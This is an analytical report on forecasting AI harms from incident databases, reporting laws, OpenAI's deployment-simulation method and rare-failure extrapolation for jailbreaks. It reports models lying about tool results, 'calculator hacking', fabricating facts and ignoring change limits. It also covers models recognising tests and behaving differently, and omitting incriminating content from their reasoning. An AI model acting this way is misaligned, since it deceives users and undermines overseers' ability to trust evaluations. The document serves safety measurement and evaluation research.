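Entries also arrive late. Of the first hundred in the May to July batch, 40 have an incident date before 2026. One concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on a facial recognition match. Late entries keep changing the counts for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions, and they make the most recent year look safer than it was. Forecasters could partly correct for this by estimating what fraction of a year's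 incidents is usually added after the year ends. They could use the AI Incident Database's old data snapshots and the chart on its *Apps and Summaries* page, which shows the gap between each incident and its first news report. The correction would fail for a new kind of harm with a longer delay, much as the early withdrawal rate for Canadian drugs did.

Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the OECD's count. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. A story that runs for months, such as a big lawsuit, can therefore be counted several times. For instance, an entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which had made headlines in 2025.

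Conversely, a single entry can stand for thousands of harms. After an update in late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images of people per hour, according to an estimate reported by TIME. At that rate, Grok would have produced more such images in 15 minutes than the AI Incident Database has entries. Paeth and colleagues have proposed filing near-identical failures as "variants" of one incident, which keeps the database manageable but leaves the number of incidents a poor guide to how many people were hurt.

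Mengesha and colleagues used software to search the AI Incident Database for cases relevant to their question about chatbots and suicidal users. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries described two harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the 2025 estimate came from three entries that each covered many users, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI. The 2025 matches also included three safety tests, in which no vulnerable person took part.

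Some harms are not discrete events. In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of childcare-benefit fraud. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty parts came into use, and the damage went on for years because some children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether this is one incident or one per family. Harms from recommendation systems that spread misinformation are even harder to count, since there may be no individual who can point to an injury.

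For release decisions, missing model names may be the worst gap in these records. The AI Incident Database has a page for incidents involving unknown generative AI tools, including a video in which a fake version of Guernsey's chief minister promoted an investment scam. Victims of a scam like this can't tell which company's model made the video. Scams and impersonation were the largest group in the May to July batch, with 27 entries. Even when the product is known, public databases usually lack the activity logs and reasoning records that would show why a system failed, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out. Without them, it is hard to judge whether the next model would fail in the same way.

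Then there is exposure. Suppose a database records 100 incidents with chatbots in one year and 200 the next, while use grows from one billion conversations to three billion:

Year 1: 100 ÷ 1 billion = 100 per billion conversations  
Year 2: 200 ÷ 3 billion = 67 per billion conversations

Recorded incidents doubled, but the rate of harm fell by a third if the same share of harms reached the database in both years. The recorded totals would be the same if journalists had lost interest and the share had fallen from 10% to 5%, but then the true number of harms would have risen from 1,000 to 4,000, and the rate would have gone up by a third.

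The OECD uses the number of AI events in the news as its denominator, and by that measure incidents have fallen as a share of coverage even though their count has risen. But more articles about AI companies' stock prices would also lower that share, even if chatbots were no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share. These shares show where attention is going but are little help in estimating incident rates.

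Incident records can supply real base rates where an authority counts both harm and exposure. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings and companies' transparency reports in their top tier of evidence, followed by estimates from several partial sources and then ranges from experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. That rule is sensible for release forecasts too, though many of the harms developers worry about most would fail it today. For these harms, a database gives only a minimum, because the true number can't be lower than the number it correctly records.

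### An index adjusted for use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure AI incidents per unit of use, much as road deaths are measured per vehicle-mile. They couldn't estimate an absolute rate from public data, so they asked whether incidents were growing faster or slower than use. They averaged four data series on incidents, each scaled to equal 1 in 2023 where data existed.

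| Incident series | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Entries on generative and frontier AI | Follows press attention; probably misses more each year |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Notices under EU law, moderation actions, reports of child abuse material | Rises when the company looks harder; some notices may be duplicates |
| Anthropic's disclosures | Banned accounts, reports of child abuse material | Same; no figures for bans in 2023 and some estimated for 2024 |
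| Lawsuits | 173 suits filed from 2023 to 2025 | Follows lawyers' interest; mostly American |

They measured use by the number of ChatGPT users, the number of Google Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the total text that models processed, and business spending on access to models. They counted business spending twice to balance the consumer figures.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6% of the 2023 level. This ratio also fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that each left out one or two of the series. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so its incident index relied on company disclosures alone, which had very little data for 2023. Leaving out any single series gave a ratio between 11.2% and 30.9% of the 2023 level.

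This is decent evidence that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, but weaker evidence that the technology became safer. Leaving out one series at a time can't reveal a bias that several series share, and Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting affects the AI Incident Database more than extra publicity does. Under-reporting could explain the whole decline only if the share of harms that gets counted had fallen about fivefold in two years. That seems like a large drop, but under-reporting could easily explain part of the decline.

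The incident rate also depends on which measure of use is the denominator. Trout and colleagues could compare incidents and use at the same company only once, for OpenAI from 2024 to 2025. Moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. OpenAI may have been catching a larger share of violations by then, which would hide some improvement. Still, this comparison deserves more weight than its place in the analysis suggests, because both numbers describe the same users and the same product. The broader usage index includes the AI in every Google search and the text that models generate while reasoning, neither of which creates much new opportunity for harm.

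Trout and colleagues argue that some flaws make their result conservative. For example, company disclosures count blocked attempts as well as completed harms, which inflates the incident index. But if blocked attempts are a constant share of the count, scaling each series to start at 1 cancels the inflation. Counting them makes the result conservative only if they grew faster than completed harms.

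Incidents can also become more severe while their average rate falls. The report contrasts a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 with wrongful-death suits in 2025, but an index that gives each a weight of one doesn't reflect the difference in severity. The index also doesn't distinguish one model from another. A developer could use the trend as a reason not to assume that harm will grow as fast as use, but would need other evidence to estimate the risk of its own next model.

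### Extrapolating the total to 2030

Forecasters can also ignore exposure and extend the yearly totals. Researchers who trained a forecast on the AI Incident Database predicted that recorded incidents would rise 6 to 11 times by 2030. They modeled the expected number of incidents in each year with Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, letting the growth rate change in 2021 and giving recent years more weight. They used a second model to divide each total among seven kinds of risk, and simulations to estimate the uncertainty. The central forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. Deliberate misuse is the largest category in 2030, at 691 incidents.

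The headline multiple is too high, based on the forecast's own figures. It is the 2030 range divided by 215, the recorded total for 2024. Dividing by the forecast's figure of 302 for 2025 gives a multiple of about 4 to 8.

To validate the model, the researchers had it predict incidents in 2022, 2023 and 2024 using only earlier data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) later gave a count of 362 incidents for 2025, which allows a rough check on that year too.

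| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | 17% |

The last row differs somewhat from the others because the researchers already had part of 2025's data when they made that forecast, and because the Stanford report uses a fuller version of the database, with 233 incidents for 2024 instead of 215.

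The model's forecasts were off by an average of about 16 incidents in the three test years, which is respectable and better than the 26 of a simple rule based on recent growth. However, the simple rule was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model's lower average error comes from a single year. The model's forecasts were also too low in all three years. Its 90% ranges contained all three outcomes only because the researchers had adjusted the width of the ranges until they did. Three one-year-ahead forecasts are also weak evidence of how well the model predicts five years ahead. Finally, the model's rules prevent the number of incidents in any category from falling, so some of the projected growth was an assumption.

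Even a perfect forecast of total incidents would be little help with a release decision, though it could help an incident database plan its staffing. The total covers every developer, and it includes incidents involving robotaxis, police facial recognition and delivery robots. The larger problem is that the forecasting model uses only the date, with no term for how capable a new system is, what safeguards it has, or whether anyone releases it. A developer choosing between public and limited access would get the same forecast of 438 incidents for 2026 either way.

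### What duties to report would add

Mandatory reports could fill the two gaps that news-based records can't, because a developer knows which of its models was involved in an incident and how much people use it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | For high-risk systems: 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
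| California | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, from 2027 | Same definition as California | – |

The EU has two channels for reporting AI incidents. Companies that provide or use systems the law classes as high-risk report to national authorities. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office, but businesses that build on those models have no such duty. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or share them with the public. Neither California's law, in force since January 2026, nor New York's requires public disclosure of the reports. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory reporting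 specific to AI.

A forecaster could easily find no report of a cyberattack that interrupted a hospital's care for 24 hours, the event in the earlier question, even if one had happened. In California, the developer would normally have to report the attack only if it reached the law's threshold for a catastrophe. In the EU, the disruption would probably not count as irreversible, so the duty to report would depend on whether a patient died or was seriously harmed.

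Harms that meet California's threshold are so rare that the reports will mostly record zeros. If 20 comparable models were released without causing a catastrophe, the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule would exclude, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 14% per model, which is too high a limit to reassure any developer. Reports of near misses would yield more data, and aviation and other high-risk industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system that does this for AI. California's clause on deceptive models is a small exception, since it can apply before anyone gets hurt.

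Developers also can't report incidents they don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company selling access to its model may never learn that a customer's chatbot gave someone dangerous advice.

Trout and colleagues recommend a nationwide US requirement to disclose severe incidents, modelled on the federal rules for cyberattacks on listed companies. They also recommend a voluntary, anonymous database at the federal standards agency, like the one NASA runs for aviation. The database would probably help forecasting more than the disclosure requirement, because it could include small failures and near misses, which happen often enough to count. Converting those counts into rates would still require developers' usage figures for each model.

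## Can replaying past conversations predict how a new model will behave?

A developer that can't get reliable incident rates from public records can produce its own estimates before release. It takes people's real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model answer them, and counts how often the answers break the developer's rules. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, the share of answers that break the rules directly forecasts the rate after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

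Three of the team published a precursor to the method, called production evaluations, in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that work could predict whether a behaviour was about to become much more common. It also reported a new fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This fault, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", later produced the method's largest error.

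### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the researchers started with conversations that people had with GPT-5.2, the previous model in the series.

1. They drew a random sample of user messages. For each one, they kept the conversation up to and including that message and deleted the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply, in conditions as close as they could get to the real product.
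3. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The researchers added any important finds to their list of categories and froze the graders, which are prompts that tell another model how to decide whether a reply belongs in a category. The share of replies that a grader flagged became the forecast.
5. After release, they ran the same graders on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compared the two rates.

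For hateful content, for example, the forecast was 25 per 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use turned out to be 39.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would have reacted to the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These four releases allow three forecasts, each from one model to the next. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern misleading conduct, such as inventing a tool's results.

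The sample leaves out a lot of usage. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded the API and the coding agent Codex, which someone attacking a hospital's network might well use.

### Which behaviours would become more common

The simplest use of the simulation is to predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports scores on these prompts in its system cards. The prompts cover only nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

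In 13 of the 27, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the challenging prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts gave no direction. Williams and colleagues count those ties as errors, which is reasonable because a developer needs an answer, but the prompts predicted the wrong direction only three times.

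A developer also can't pick out those 13 cases before release, because which cases qualify depends on how much the rates later change. Over all 27 comparisons, the score was 20 correct to 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose outcomes the researchers had not seen when they finalized their forecasts, each method got seven of nine right.

By the published rates, the simulation predicted a large change, by a factor of at least 1.5, in 12 of the 27 cases. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of them, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in seven. That is good enough for staff to use the predictions to decide where to look before a release, although some rest on very few conversations. For example, the simulated rate of extremist content for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which is a difference of one conversation in a sample of 200,000.

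### How close the predicted rates were

Simulation also predicts the rate itself. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases). The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

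These figures are less impressive than they sound. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so repeating last year's rates can also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that the model would behave like GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

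The individual categories show where the simulation helped and where it did damage (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
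| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate tripled, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate also tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

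### The preregistered test

Williams and colleagues preregistered their predictions for GPT-5.4, filing them and their scoring method before seeing the outcomes so that they couldn't adjust either one to fit. They predicted that the simulation would outperform both the assumption that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 and estimates based on the challenging prompts. Those estimates were a weak baseline because they came from a line fitted, for each category, to the scores and real rates of only three earlier models.

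They scored each forecast with a version of the logarithmic score. If the forecast rate is *p*, and graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the penalty per reply is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

and lower is better. They subtracted the rival's penalty from the simulation's in each category and averaged the differences. To test whether the average could be luck, they used the fact that if the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. They therefore flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the result favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real one. The *p*-value is that share.

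The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs and corrected them. Williams and colleagues report all three stages:

| Stage | Against "nothing changes" | Against challenging prompts |
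|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | Better in 11 of 20 categories, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The March forecasts are the only ones that the researchers describe as made before release, and they did not significantly beat either rival. (Even "before release" is doubtful by a day. The system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was to begin seven days after release, began on 12 March. This hardly matters, since there were no outcomes to see yet.)

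The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts. But GPT-5.4 had been in public use for six weeks by then, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have those weeks to improve its simulation. OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts only as preregistered.

Both corrections made the simulation compare less favorably. One fixed a faulty calculation that had made the challenging prompts look worse. The other fixed a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the team had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The simulation still beats the challenging prompts in the final analysis, and 24 of the 512 sign combinations would give a result at least as strong. Williams and colleagues rightly say that this should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The simulation has no demonstrated advantage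 over assuming that nothing changes.

That last result depends on a few categories, because the score gives most weight to common behaviours. The simulation did much worse than the old rate on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and its gain on lying about tools offset only about three-fifths of that loss. The other 17 categories together hardly affected the total. The simulation predicted the real rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the nine stable ones. The noise it adds in stable categories therefore cancels much of its gain in the others.

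The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate above about 1 in 35,000. The audit of real conversations found none. The threshold assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at the threshold would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. However, there is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. When the researchers ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only new misbehaviour they knew of in the whole period, but that behaviour was fairly common.

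### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people start asking the new model for different things. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by having the model respond again to the openings of its own real conversations. Any difference between the rate in this rerun and GPT-5.4's rate in real use comes from the simulation, and the difference between the rerun and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations.

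The simulation caused most of the worst errors. If it had reproduced the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts of later models will show whether the fix is good enough.

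Changes in use will be harder to deal with. In the typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks of a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation arose because OpenAI updated the standing instructions that ChatGPT's models receive. A forecast of the rate after release therefore has to specify the weeks it covers. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get a broad range of conversations, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

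### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Any forecast based on tests assumes that the model will behave the same way with real users. If the model recognises tests and behaves better during them, the forecast will be too low. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In one training run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the rate at which a model showed such awareness rose from 2% early in training to 20.6% late in training.

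Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that usually reveal a test. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from real use or a test. The copies labelled 98.9 to 100% of conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. They gave that label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations they mislabelled involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

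The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. The model reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of cases in those tests. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate on every measure.

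This is the method's clearest advantage over conventional tests, but in this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a capable model might notice the difference in style. This concern is more pressing for newer models. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra, called the model's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about its alignment because the model so often recognised tests.

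### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the model only has to write a reply. It is harder to replay the work of a coding agent, which edits files, runs programs and contacts other computers, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. The developer can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, since it could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict. The files and services have also usually changed since the original task.

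OpenAI uses a second model to simulate each tool's response. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the second model a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed another model pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated transcript in 11.6% of pairs when the second model had none of these resources, and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

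That standard relied on a judge based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might detect differences it missed. The researchers also used only tasks for which they had the complete code, and these may be simpler than the rest. Still, when they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder because the model may take different steps and need tool responses missing from the original record.

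OpenAI has used the technique on several models before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in internal coding work, almost always in minor ways. Some of the increases were in how often the model ignored limits on what it could change, or started work when the user had only asked a question. The rate of misbehaviour at the second-highest severity level was 0.01% for both models, and no case reached the highest level. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks and found about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

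### A version for outsiders

Regulators and academics can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 conversation openings from WildChat, then compared the rates of bad behavior with those in real ChatGPT use. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

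Most outsiders also can't read the model's reasoning, which the graders use to judge misaligned behaviour. When the graders didn't have it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

Predictions from WildChat are surprisingly good, given that its conversations are two or three years old and rather plain. About two-thirds of those sampled in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. WildChat did worst on the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times those in other categories. That multiple must rest on a different kind of average from their other results, because they report a mean error of only 3.6 across all eight misalignment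 categories, including these six. Still, it is clear enough that WildChat predicts agent-related problems less well, so a regulator could use it to check a chatbot but not a coding agent.

Public conversations, unlike private ones, can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat openings and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes test scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Either everyday conversations reveal something about behaviour in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which, so a forecaster worried about severe harm should not assume the first.

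### Forecasts in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts from the method in the system cards for at least three models. The three cards can't be strung together into a track record, as their figures for harassment show:

| System card | Forecast per 100,000 replies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 46.6 | The paper later measured 63.4 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 56 | OpenAI could not fairly check it |
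| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 8.6 | – |

The GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4, closer than the paper's April revision (36.5). This is only one category, but it shows that the "improved" simulation was not more accurate in every category.

OpenAI called the GPT-5.5 forecasts experimental when it published them. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison with real GPT-5.5 rates to be feasible. OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority for future cards. The missing comparison is a serious gap, because a published forecast is useful largely because it can be scored. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and running them on the new conversations, even after it has built better graders.

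Nearly all of the 85% drop in harassment suggested by the figure of 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol must come from changes in measurement, because OpenAI found no significant change from GPT-5.5 in the same card when it simulated both models in the same way. For this reason, OpenAI now emphasizes differences between two simulations. It predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses on mental health. It used a lenient statistical threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories at once. If it tested the same 11 kinds of disallowed content as the paper, about one would cross that threshold by chance.

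The card also includes a check that a developer can make before release. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations and compared the resulting rates with its real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so the simulation itself seems to have become quite accurate. The check doesn't measure errors from changes in how people use the model, which nobody can measure until the new model is out.

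OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk, and released the model. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI had said it would investigate further if the most safety-relevant categories deteriorated more substantially, but it did not specify what rate would trigger further investigation.

### What the rates leave out

The same graders produce both the forecast and the result that OpenAI compares it with. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it will miss about half both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. Good scores are therefore evidence that the method predicts what the graders will flag, but little evidence that the graders are right.

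The weakness is greatest when grading depends on the model's reasoning. For instance, OpenAI's category of fabricated facts covers claims the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. A model that stopped including doubts in its reasoning would appear to have improved, even if it fabricated facts just as often. This is already a practical concern, because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Human reviewers could catch some of these cases by checking a random sample of replies, including ones the graders passed.

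Old conversations also contain few requests for things that only the new model can do. For example, people had little reason to ask earlier models for the kind of hacking that put GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's Critical level. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in abilities. Attackers' new methods are missing too, since the conversations include only the tricks that people tried on the old model.

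The method also cannot detect very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, so behaviour that occurs 5,000 times in every billion messages could be missed. Finding rarer failures requires searching for them deliberately or extrapolating from the failures that do appear.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would predict only the model's behaviour, not the resulting harm. In the earlier example of a cyberattack on a hospital, it would supply the first of the four probabilities but not the other three. The forecast also covers the model alone, without the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds, so real users should see fewer bad replies than it predicts. For accidents such as a wrong dose of medicine, a developer could better estimate the harm by adding a grader that detects the dangerous advice. It could then multiply the rate at which the new model gives that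 advice by the number of people who ask, but it would still need to find out how many people follow the advice they receive.

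## Can jailbreaks and other rare failures be forecast from small tests?

A replay of past conversations can miss failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a bigger test is a slow way to find them. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing one. By the 3/*n* rule, even if a test of 1 million finds no failures, there could still be about 3,000 in a billion conversations.

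A count of zero also doesn't show how small the risk is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that random sampling can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller. To estimate such small risks, a forecaster has to learn something from the test inputs that did not cause a failure.

### Learning from inputs that did not fail

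*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to forecast rare failures from small tests. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both get refusals in a test, although one would produce the behaviour once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measure these probabilities for a small set of inputs, look at how quickly the highest ones rise as the set grows, and extend the trend to the number of inputs expected after release.

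To make the trend easier to extend, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. The score rises as *p* does. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that the largest values in big samples usually follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern. If they do, plotting the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of inputs above them gives roughly a straight line.

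Call the line's slope *a* (which is negative) and its intercept *b*, and let *Q* be the score that only one input in *n* exceeds. Then

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

Since log(1/*n*) is the same as −log *n*, this gives

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

The paper's next line has log *n* − *b* instead, which appears to be a sign error. The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

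Suppose that 1% of test inputs have an elicitation probability above 0.000001, and 0.1% have one above 0.0001. The scores at these two thresholds are −2.63 and −2.22, so *a* is about −5.7 and *b* about −19.5. Each further tenfold increase in the number of inputs adds another 0.41 to the score:

| Share of inputs above the threshold | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
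| 0.1% | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01% (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 0.001% (forecast) | −1.41 | 0.017 |

In a test of 1,000 such prompts, the best one for an attacker would work about once in 10,000 tries. Among 100,000 similar prompts, the best would work about once in 60. (With the sign as printed in the paper, the answer would be 0.996, or nearly every time.)

The forecast depends on very few inputs. In a test of 1,000 prompts, a single prompt largely determines the 0.1% threshold. If the true threshold were half the measured value of 0.0001, the final forecast would be 0.006 instead of 0.017. If it were double, the forecast would be 0.04.

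### How accurate the extrapolation was

The main experiments used requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each chemical or agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without trained refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the base models Anthropic had made them from. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

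Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous kind, since they encourage a developer to release a model it should have fixed. The researchers also forecast how many inputs would have an elicitation probability above a set level, and the chance of at least one failure if the model answered every input once. Converted from logarithms, the average errors were:

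| Quantity | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of inputs above a set level | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 inputs) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

An average error of a factor of 50 seems high when 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The average absolute difference between forecast and truth was under 0.02, so most of those misses probably involved probabilities too small to worry about.

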